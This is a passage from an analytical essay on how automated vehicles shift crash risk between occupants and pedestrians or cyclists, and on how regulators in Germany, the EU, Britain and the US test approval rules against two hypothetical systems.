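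Rule 9 clearly forbids steering towards Janey to save Jerry, but is less clear on whether the car must steer into the ravine when it is already heading for her. In its commentary, the commission rejects any duty on a car user to sacrifice his own life for others, and says that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. But it then repeats that those involved must not sacrifice those who are not. Kauppinen would send Jerry into the ravine, but the commission's text could support either answer.

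The commentary is more helpful on ordinary driving, where it accepts programming that reduces the number of victims if this lowers every road user's risk equally. This is stricter than Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition that nobody's risk may rise. A fleet that drifted towards small cars might fail the commentary's test, though it would be odd to say that it had "sacrificed" their drivers. The commission could not agree on what a vehicle should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them.

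### People who still drive themselves

Drivers of ordinary cars are involved in traffic by any definition, so rules for bystanders don't protect them. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, argues that they need protection while human-driven and automated vehicles share the roads. In one of Berkey's cases, a human-driven car has swerved around an animal and stopped across the road with two people inside. An automated SUV can't stop in time and has three options:

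| What the SUV does | Danger to its passenger | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the stopped car | 10% chance of a moderately serious injury | The car's passenger almost certainly dies |
| Swerves into a wall | 2% chance of death, 30% of serious injury | None |
| Swerves across the other lane | 10% chance of a minor injury | 70% chance that an oncoming truck hits the car, probably killing both people |

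Swerving across the other lane is the safest option for the SUV's passenger, so software that put that passenger first would choose it. It is also the worst option for everyone else, with about 1.3 expected deaths in the stopped car. The SUV would probably not touch another vehicle, so a count of crashes based on contact would leave this one off the SUV's record. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner could also miss the danger, because it assumes that the automated vehicle's movements don't affect the risk of a collision between other road users.

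Berkey would divide the risks of the road as equally as possible unless there is a compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm is such a reason and takes priority over equality, so this principle avoids the levelling-down problem. Pedestrians and cyclists might be entitled to better than equal treatment because they endanger others much less than cars do. Berkey largely agrees with Kauppinen on this point, and suggests that it may be wrong to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several passengers.

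The main worry about software that favours passengers is that it would move risk onto people who can't afford an automated vehicle. Berkey expects these vehicles to be available at first mainly to richer people. If everyone could afford one, Berkey would allow some priority for its passengers, since people who kept driving would be choosing to impose extra risk on others. Cheap driverless taxis would reduce the worry, but only for people who live where the taxis operate.

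One objection is that large SUVs already protect their occupants at the expense of people in smaller cars, and few people think it wrong to make them. Berkey finds those vehicles troubling too. Another is that buyers might reject automated cars that didn't put them first, and everyone would then lose the safety benefits. Berkey concedes that cars that put their buyers first would be better than no automated cars if those were the only options, but thinks manufacturers could persuade buyers to accept the alternative by showing how safe it is. Berkey also holds that no company should be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their passengers, but that once one has done so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow, which would make the duty rather fragile in practice.

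Berkey recognises that manufacturers won't write a separate instruction for every kind of crash, because vehicles learn much of their behaviour from data. This makes the principle harder to enforce. If software has learned how much room to leave a cyclist, an investigator may find no number like the one in the 2015 patent, and would then have to measure how the vehicle behaves around different people over many miles.

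### Judging recklessness in a fraction of a second

Rules about passengers and bystanders mostly depend on where people are. A rule that gives less protection to reckless people also depends on what they knew and intended, which a vehicle would have to judge while they were in front of it. Kauppinen describes two cyclists who ride out in front of a car. Drivers tend to honk at the cyclist who assumes the driver will give way, but not at the one who didn't notice the car. A computer would have to tell them apart from posture, glances and context.

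Kauppinen wrote when automated vehicles still sometimes misread traffic lights and overlooked stop signs. Driverless taxis have since become much better at junctions, but detecting a person accurately doesn't reveal why she ran into the road. The area of legal movement in the 2022 planner shows at most that someone has probably broken a rule. The planner would treat a man running across the road for a dare the same as one fleeing an attacker. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Kauppinen, but argue that imperfect information is no reason to leave ethics out of the software. The German commission was more doubtful that software could replace a responsible driver's moral judgment in an emergency.

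Discounting a person's safety too much is worse than discounting it too little. Suppose a planner halves the weight it gives to the safety of anyone who enters the road illegally. Of 100 such people, perhaps 30 are reckless and the other 70 are children, confused, or misled by a broken signal. Those 70 get less protection than they are owed. With no discount, the 30 reckless people would get the same protection as everyone else, which would be unfair only on the rare occasions when protecting them endangered someone innocent. This is a strong reason to set r at or near zero for people on foot. The small discount for heavy vehicles is easier to justify, because estimating a truck's mass doesn't require inferring its driver's intentions.

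## Approval rules that limit the shifting of risk

Whether a transfer of deaths is permissible depends partly on the rule a government uses to approve automated vehicles. Systems A and B from the earlier example can be used to test such rules. Both cut total deaths from 100 to 70, but pedestrian and cyclist deaths fall from 25 to 20 under system A and rise to 35 under system B.

### Positive risk balance

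The German ethics commission's 2017 code sets a rule about total harm. Rule 2, which Koopman and Widen quote, allows the licensing of automated systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks, now usually known as a positive risk balance. Under Rule 3, risks that technology cannot avoid are acceptable as long as the balance is positive. The German car industry has since made positive risk balance its main guide to acceptable safety.

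Systems A and B both pass Rule 2. A critic of system B might cite Rule 3, because the ten extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are avoidable if a better detector would have prevented them. Under the code, designers should also minimise the risk to vulnerable road users. But neither provision limits how many deaths may be shifted from one group to another.

A rule about the total can also give different results in different places. *Automated Vehicles: joint report* (2022), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, cites Transport for London figures for 2019. That year, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the city, compared with 575 car occupants. If system B changed these figures by the same percentages as in the example, raising harm to people outside cars by 40 percent and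 cutting harm to occupants by 53 percent, the total would rise from 3,722 to about 4,670. System B would therefore fail in London, although it passed in the country as a whole. System A would cut London's total by about 22 percent.

### No category of road user worse off

An expert group set up by the European Commission went further in 2020. Its first recommendation, as Koopman and Widen summarize it, is that no category of road user should face a higher risk of harm than before, even if total harm falls. This resembles Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition that nobody's risk may rise, but it applies to categories, which regulators can count, instead of individuals. If vehicle occupants are one category and pedestrians and cyclists are another, system A passes and system B fails.

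The group's fifth recommendation is that automated vehicles should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk, for example by slowing down more than a human driver would near people on foot. Whether system A meets this recommendation depends on how one measures inequality. Suppose people travel 30 times as far in vehicles as they do on foot or by bicycle. Per mile, a pedestrian or cyclist is then ten times as likely to die as a vehicle occupant. Under system A everyone is safer, but occupants' risk falls by a larger proportion, so the ratio rises from 10 to 12. The absolute difference between the two risks falls by almost a fifth. System A therefore increases inequality if it is measured by the ratio, but reduces it if it is measured by the difference.

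The choice of categories matters even more. If a regulator separates culpable drivers from other occupants, system A fails the first recommendation, because deaths among the other occupants rise from 35 to 50. A broad category can also hide a higher risk to some of its members. Suppose five of the 25 pedestrians and cyclists who die now are children, and that under system A six children and 14 adults die. Total deaths in the group fall to 20, even though more children die.

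A company that could pick its own categories would have a reason to pick broad ones. It would be better for the regulator to choose them before seeing any results, and to include groups it already has some reason to worry about, such as children and wheelchair users. But a long list makes false alarms more likely. If a regulator tests ten categories separately, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will look worse off when nothing has changed. The regulator should therefore investigate a bad result in one category before deciding whether to withdraw approval.

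### Why a regulator cannot easily monitor innocent people

The argument about reckless drivers suggests a different category, people who are not culpable. A rule that their deaths must not rise would reject both system A and system B, because innocent deaths rise from 60 to 70 in each.

Such a rule would also be very hard to apply. The regulator would need a finding about the conduct of every person who died, and no official table contains one. Because risk is measured as deaths per amount of travel, the regulator would also need to know how much people travel while they are not being reckless, and the same person may be culpable on one trip and innocent on another. It is easy to establish that a victim was riding a bicycle, but whether she was careful may depend on what she saw just before the crash.

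A regulator can still protect many innocent people indirectly. Most pedestrians and cyclists, and nearly all children, are in categories that it can count. It can protect careful people inside vehicles by comparing the system with sober, attentive drivers instead of all drivers, which is roughly Britain's approach.

### The three British standards

The Law Commissions asked whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. Of 89 respondents, 22 chose the first standard, five the second and 24 the third. The other 38 proposed variations or something else.

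Systems A and B are both safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. By the earlier calculation, about 39 occupants would die if everyone drove as carefully as careful riders do. Assuming that careful drivers are no more dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists than drivers in general, at most 25 people outside vehicles would also die. The total would be at most about 64 deaths, compared with 70 under either system.

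The careful-driver standard alone does not prevent a transfer of deaths. Suppose that under a third system, ten occupants and 35 pedestrians and cyclists die. The total of 45 would be lower than under careful human drivers, unless those drivers killed hardly any pedestrians, but people outside vehicles would be in as much danger as under system B.

The fault-accident standard is the least suitable for detecting a transfer. Its few supporters thought it would be easier to measure than careful driving. But system B might meet the standard if police blamed most of the extra pedestrian victims for crossing in the wrong place.

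The Law Commissions also raised the problem that the average driver standard includes drunk and dangerous drivers. When one of these drivers kills someone, society treats the death as a crime. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving. A system that only had to match the average could sometimes drive as badly as these drivers do. Regulators would then have to accept the resulting deaths as a normal part of automated driving, and there would be no driver to punish.

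The Law Commissions left the choice of safety standard to ministers, because it depends on which risks the public will accept. But they recorded that nobody in their consultations thought the economic or social benefits of automation could justify more road injuries. Motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians and horse riders all told them that vehicles must be safe around every existing kind of road user. The Law Commissions expected the published standard to reflect this, and suggested that it might include measurements to check whether disabled people were at greater risk than before. Ministers already have a legal duty to consider equality in such decisions.

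### The Automated Vehicles Act and its unfinished principles

Parliament adopted two of these ideas in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The transport secretary must write a Statement of Safety Principles that aims to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without them. An authorised vehicle must also be able to drive "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules.

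Neither aim mentions particular groups of road users. The government intended to cover these groups in the Statement, according to PACTS (2024), a parliamentary advisory council on transport safety. The Department for Transport published a draft on June 17, 2026, in its *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation*. The draft's sixth principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The seventh is that they should interact safely with everyone, especially the people most at risk in a collision.

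System B, which raises deaths among pedestrians and cyclists by 40 percent, would presumably violate the sixth principle, but a smaller rise might not. If their deaths rose from 25 to 26 while total deaths fell from 100 to 60, the change would breach the European expert group's recommendation, but a British minister could argue that the increase was not disproportionate. The draft is weaker here than the Law Commissions expected. It is also hard to reconcile with the consultation document itself, where the department writes that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. Some flexibility is sensible, since a strict rule would let one extra death block a change that saved 40 people. But the draft doesn't explain what the increase has to be in proportion to.

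Under the tenth principle, the human baseline should be drivers in similar places and circumstances who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. This gives careful passengers some protection, while the sixth principle protects people outside the vehicle.

The draft contains no numerical target. The department argues that British fleets will for some time be too small to produce statistically significant results, and that crash counts arrive too late to inform authorisation decisions. It proposes to judge behaviour instead, such as how well a vehicle anticipates hazards and how it treats other road users. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers and the roads will become safer.

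That inference is plausible for ordinary driving but weaker for rare failures. A vehicle could pass every test with pedestrians and still fail, once every few million miles, to recognise a person in an unusual posture. The Act partly deals with this by requiring the transport secretary to monitor the vehicles in use and publish a report every year. If those reports gave injuries and mileage by type of road user, they could reveal a transfer of risk that the tests had missed.

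The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the industry body ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first Statement before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle under the Act. The government expects the whole framework to be ready by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a minister's letter, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

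### Federal rules in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal test. The Congressional Research Service (2026) names NHTSA as the agency mainly responsible for overseeing automated vehicles, but NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment and crash protection. A company could therefore sell either system A or system B if the vehicles had the required brakes, lights and airbags.

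NHTSA can seek a recall afterwards if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen list factors that help decide whether a risk is unreasonable, including how useful the product is, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a different design could avoid it. In practice the agency looks at particular dangerous behaviours rather than a vehicle's overall record, which can protect a group of road users even when that record is good. In 2022 Tesla recalled vehicles that rolled through stop signs, without anyone having to show that they were more dangerous overall than human drivers. NHTSA could demand a repair if system B's extra deaths came from one identifiable fault, such as failing to detect cyclists at night, but there might be no single defect to recall if they came from many small misjudgements.

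NHTSA plans to test automated vehicles for "behavioral competencies," according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wants objective standards that let manufacturers know for certain whether their vehicles comply, and he aims to finish them before President Trump's term ends. The effort follows incidents in which Waymo's vehicles passed stopped school buses and drove through construction zones at speed. Tests for such situations would protect schoolchildren and road workers, who might otherwise bear more of the risk. NHTSA also intends to choose measures for tracking safety outcomes, which could show harm by type of road user if the agency asked companies for the necessary data.

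At the same time, NHTSA is removing requirements written for human drivers. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles that no human will drive. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that at the end of July NHTSA cleared the driverless-taxi company Zoox to deploy its vehicles commercially. Koopman and Widen warn that exempting large numbers of vehicles from the standards can amount to deregulation, though removing a pedal that nobody would use doesn't in itself put pedestrians in more danger.

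In September, the US Department of Transportation promised the first federal standards for how competently automated vehicles drive (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). Holland & Knight (2026) later noted that the strategy creates no binding obligations. In mid-September, Congress was still negotiating its next big transport law (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*).

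### UN and EU approval

European countries require a vehicle to be approved before it is sold. Independent testers check the vehicle, and a government authority then issues a certificate. Many of the technical rules come from a United Nations body, the Economic Commission for Europe. Its Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. Deaths are unlikely to shift to pedestrians on these roads because few people walk there.

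A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. The Department for Transport wrote in June 2026 that the regulation would come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The draft sets the minimum standard at a competent and careful human driver, so it would count against both systems A and B. It also requires the company to have a system for managing safety, present a structured argument that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, and report on how the vehicle performs in use.

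Countries still have to decide what a careful driver is. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition for lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Such a driver would be well above average, but examiners assess how a person drives and don't consider who would be hurt if thousands of vehicles drove the same way.

Since 2022, the EU has also had its own regulation for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. It requires the driving system to be free of unreasonable safety risks to the vehicle's occupants and other road users. Because it names both groups, an approval authority could object to system B even though the total had fallen, but only if it judged the added risk to pedestrians unreasonable.

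### Koopman and Widen's six conditions

Koopman and Widen think that no single measure can show that an automated vehicle is safe enough. They want it to meet six conditions at once:

- It has a positive risk balance compared with human drivers in similar conditions and in vehicles with similar safety features.
- It transfers as little risk as possible, and no net risk to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
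- It hardly ever drives negligently, and it is good at avoiding crashes that other people start.
- Its maker follows the safety standards that the industry has agreed.
- None of its particular behaviours poses an unreasonable risk.
- Its maker deals with questions of fairness, openness and accountability, and doesn't use a human supervisor as a shield against blame.

System B fails the second condition. System A passes it if its record for children, disabled people and other vulnerable groups is as good as its record for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole. System A might still fail the first condition if its advantage came only from a risk subsidy, such as automatic emergency braking.

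The conditions catch different problems. The fleet in their earlier example, which made pedestrians far safer but rolled through stop signs, would pass the transfer condition but fail the negligence condition. A fleet that obeyed every rule but was often hit from behind by motorcyclists might pass the negligence condition but fail the transfer condition.

Koopman and Widen also suggest a simple limit on emergency manoeuvres. Once a vehicle's software predicts that it will hit someone, the vehicle may try to avoid that person or reduce the harm, but it may not choose a path that would hurt anybody who was safe on the original one. It could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. Koopman and Widen accept that this rule will not always minimise harm, but they think it is defensible until people agree on something better. The rule resembles Hübner and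 White's first way of deciding who is involved in a crash, and is similarly hard to apply to software that constantly compares many paths.

The main weakness of the list is that a company has to pass every item, even though some items are vague. "Disadvantaged" could describe many groups, and Koopman and Widen don't say how small a rise in risk would count as a transfer. If a safe system has a 90 percent chance of meeting each condition, and the chances are independent, it will meet all six only 53 percent of the time. That may be acceptable, but regulators should expect to reject some systems that would have saved lives.

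### The evidence each rule needs

The table applies the rules to the two systems and gives the main evidence a regulator would need for a real fleet.

| Rule | System A | System B | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Passes | Passes | Total deaths and injuries, compared with human driving on similar roads |
| No category worse off (occupants; pedestrians and cyclists) | Passes | Fails | Injuries and amount of travel for each category |
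| No more innocent deaths | Fails | Fails | A finding about each victim's conduct |
| As safe as careful drivers | Fails | Fails | The crash rate of sober, attentive drivers |
| No disproportionate increase for any group (British draft) | Passes | Probably fails | Injuries by group, and a definition of "disproportionate" |
| US federal standards and recalls | No overall test | No overall test, but a recall is possible | Equipment and crash tests, and reports of dangerous behaviour |
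| Koopman and Widen's six conditions | Depends on details the example leaves out | Fails | Most of the above, plus audits of the company |

Even the total is hard to compare fairly. Koopman and Widen point out that Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate per mile of its safest. A fleet that drove only on the safest type could look about five times safer than human drivers on the most dangerous type, even if it drove no better.

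Small improvements are also the hardest to prove. The Law Commissions cite research showing that comparing deaths could take billions of miles of driving. The distance needed grows roughly with the square of the precision required, so confirming a 10 percent improvement takes about four times as many miles as confirming a 20 percent one. Even if a good system easily meets a rule that requires only a slight improvement, it is very hard to confirm that it does.

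The numbers are even smaller for separate groups, so the result depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. When there is no evidence, a new fleet passes if the regulator must show that it has raised the risk to cyclists, but fails if the company must show that it hasn't. Using injury data can help with this problem. Waymo's record on cyclist injuries could already meet a reasonable version of the second, stricter test, whereas its record on cyclist deaths could not do so for decades.

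Before a vehicle goes into use, regulators have to rely on simulations, track tests, supervised driving and the company's own safety argument. One engineering firm told the Law Commissions that at this stage a safety standard can only be "a guiding philosophy". Koopman and Widen put more weight on industry standards for the same reason. These standards require a company to look for foreseeable dangers, and a regulator can check that it has done so before anyone is hurt, though following them doesn't prove that a system will save lives.

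### What waiting for proof costs

In 2017 Kalra and Groves argued against waiting for automated vehicles to become nearly perfect. They reasoned that if the vehicles are even slightly safer than human drivers, every year of delay means more deaths, and that the vehicles may improve faster once they are in use. British developers made the same argument to the Law Commissions, and the Department for Transport relies on it in declining to ask for more than careful driving.

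Delaying approval can lead to many deaths. If automated vehicles did a tenth of American driving and were 10 percent safer than the drivers they replaced, they would prevent roughly 400 of the country's approximately 40,000 annual road deaths. A five-year delay would therefore result in about 2,000 additional deaths.

But this assumes that we know the vehicles are safer. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they are 10 percent safer and a 40 percent chance that they are 10 percent more dangerous. The expected saving is 0.6 × 400 − 0.4 × 400, or 80 lives a year, which is 400 over five years. If the regulator could detect the worse outcome and withdraw the vehicles after one year, approving them would save an expected 0.6 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 400, or 1,040 lives over the same five years. Good monitoring therefore strengthens the case for early approval, and a company that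 wants to start early has less reason to object to publishing its mileage and injury figures.

A tenth of American driving would normally involve about 4,000 deaths a year, enough to reveal a 10 percent change in the total within a year. Only about 110 of those killed would be cyclists, so a 10 percent rise in cyclist deaths could easily be mistaken for chance. To detect such a rise, a regulator would have to look at cyclist injuries as well.

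Over 250 million miles, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths, so a small fleet that drove that far each year and was 10 percent safer would save roughly one person every three years. Keeping such a fleet small while evidence builds up would directly cause few extra deaths. Kalra and Groves could reply that a slow start delays everything that follows. If automation would eventually save 20,000 Americans a year, starting one year later would eventually mean about 20,000 more deaths. A regulator can avoid much of this delay by letting small fleets start on the strength of tests and asking for more evidence as they grow. One expert made a similar suggestion to the Law Commissions, proposing a standard that begins at 5 percent safer than human drivers and rises by another 5 percent every other year.

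Approving a weak system could also cause delay. Koopman and Widen think an industry that talks only about total deaths will lose the public's trust when its vehicles cause crashes that a competent driver would have avoided. They cite the Tianjin survey mentioned earlier, which also suggested that broad acceptance, rather than tolerance, would take a hundredfold improvement. People may settle for less once they have used the vehicles, but it would be unwise to count on much patience for vehicles that are 10 percent safer.

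Some defenders of early deployment would even accept more deaths now if that led to a much safer system later. This also transfers deaths, from future road users to present ones. It is harder to justify than Kalra and Groves's proposal, because the people who die now gain nothing from the later improvement, and the improvement might not come.

Delay is most troubling for a rule against transfers when the choice is between system B and no automation. For every 100 people who die now, rejecting system B for a year would spare ten pedestrians and cyclists and leave 40 vehicle occupants to die. All 40 are culpable drivers in the example, but the European expert group's recommendation does not depend on their being at fault, and the same number would die if they were careful.

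Regulators seldom face such a stark choice, because they can limit where and how a system operates. Suppose half of system B's benefit to occupants comes on motorways, where there are almost no pedestrians or cyclists. If the regulator approved it only there, 80 people would die instead of 100, and nobody outside a vehicle would be worse off. Approving it everywhere would save another ten lives overall, but ten more pedestrians and cyclists would die. The company could win approval for city streets by fixing the software or making the cars drive more slowly there, and it would have a strong commercial reason to do so soon.
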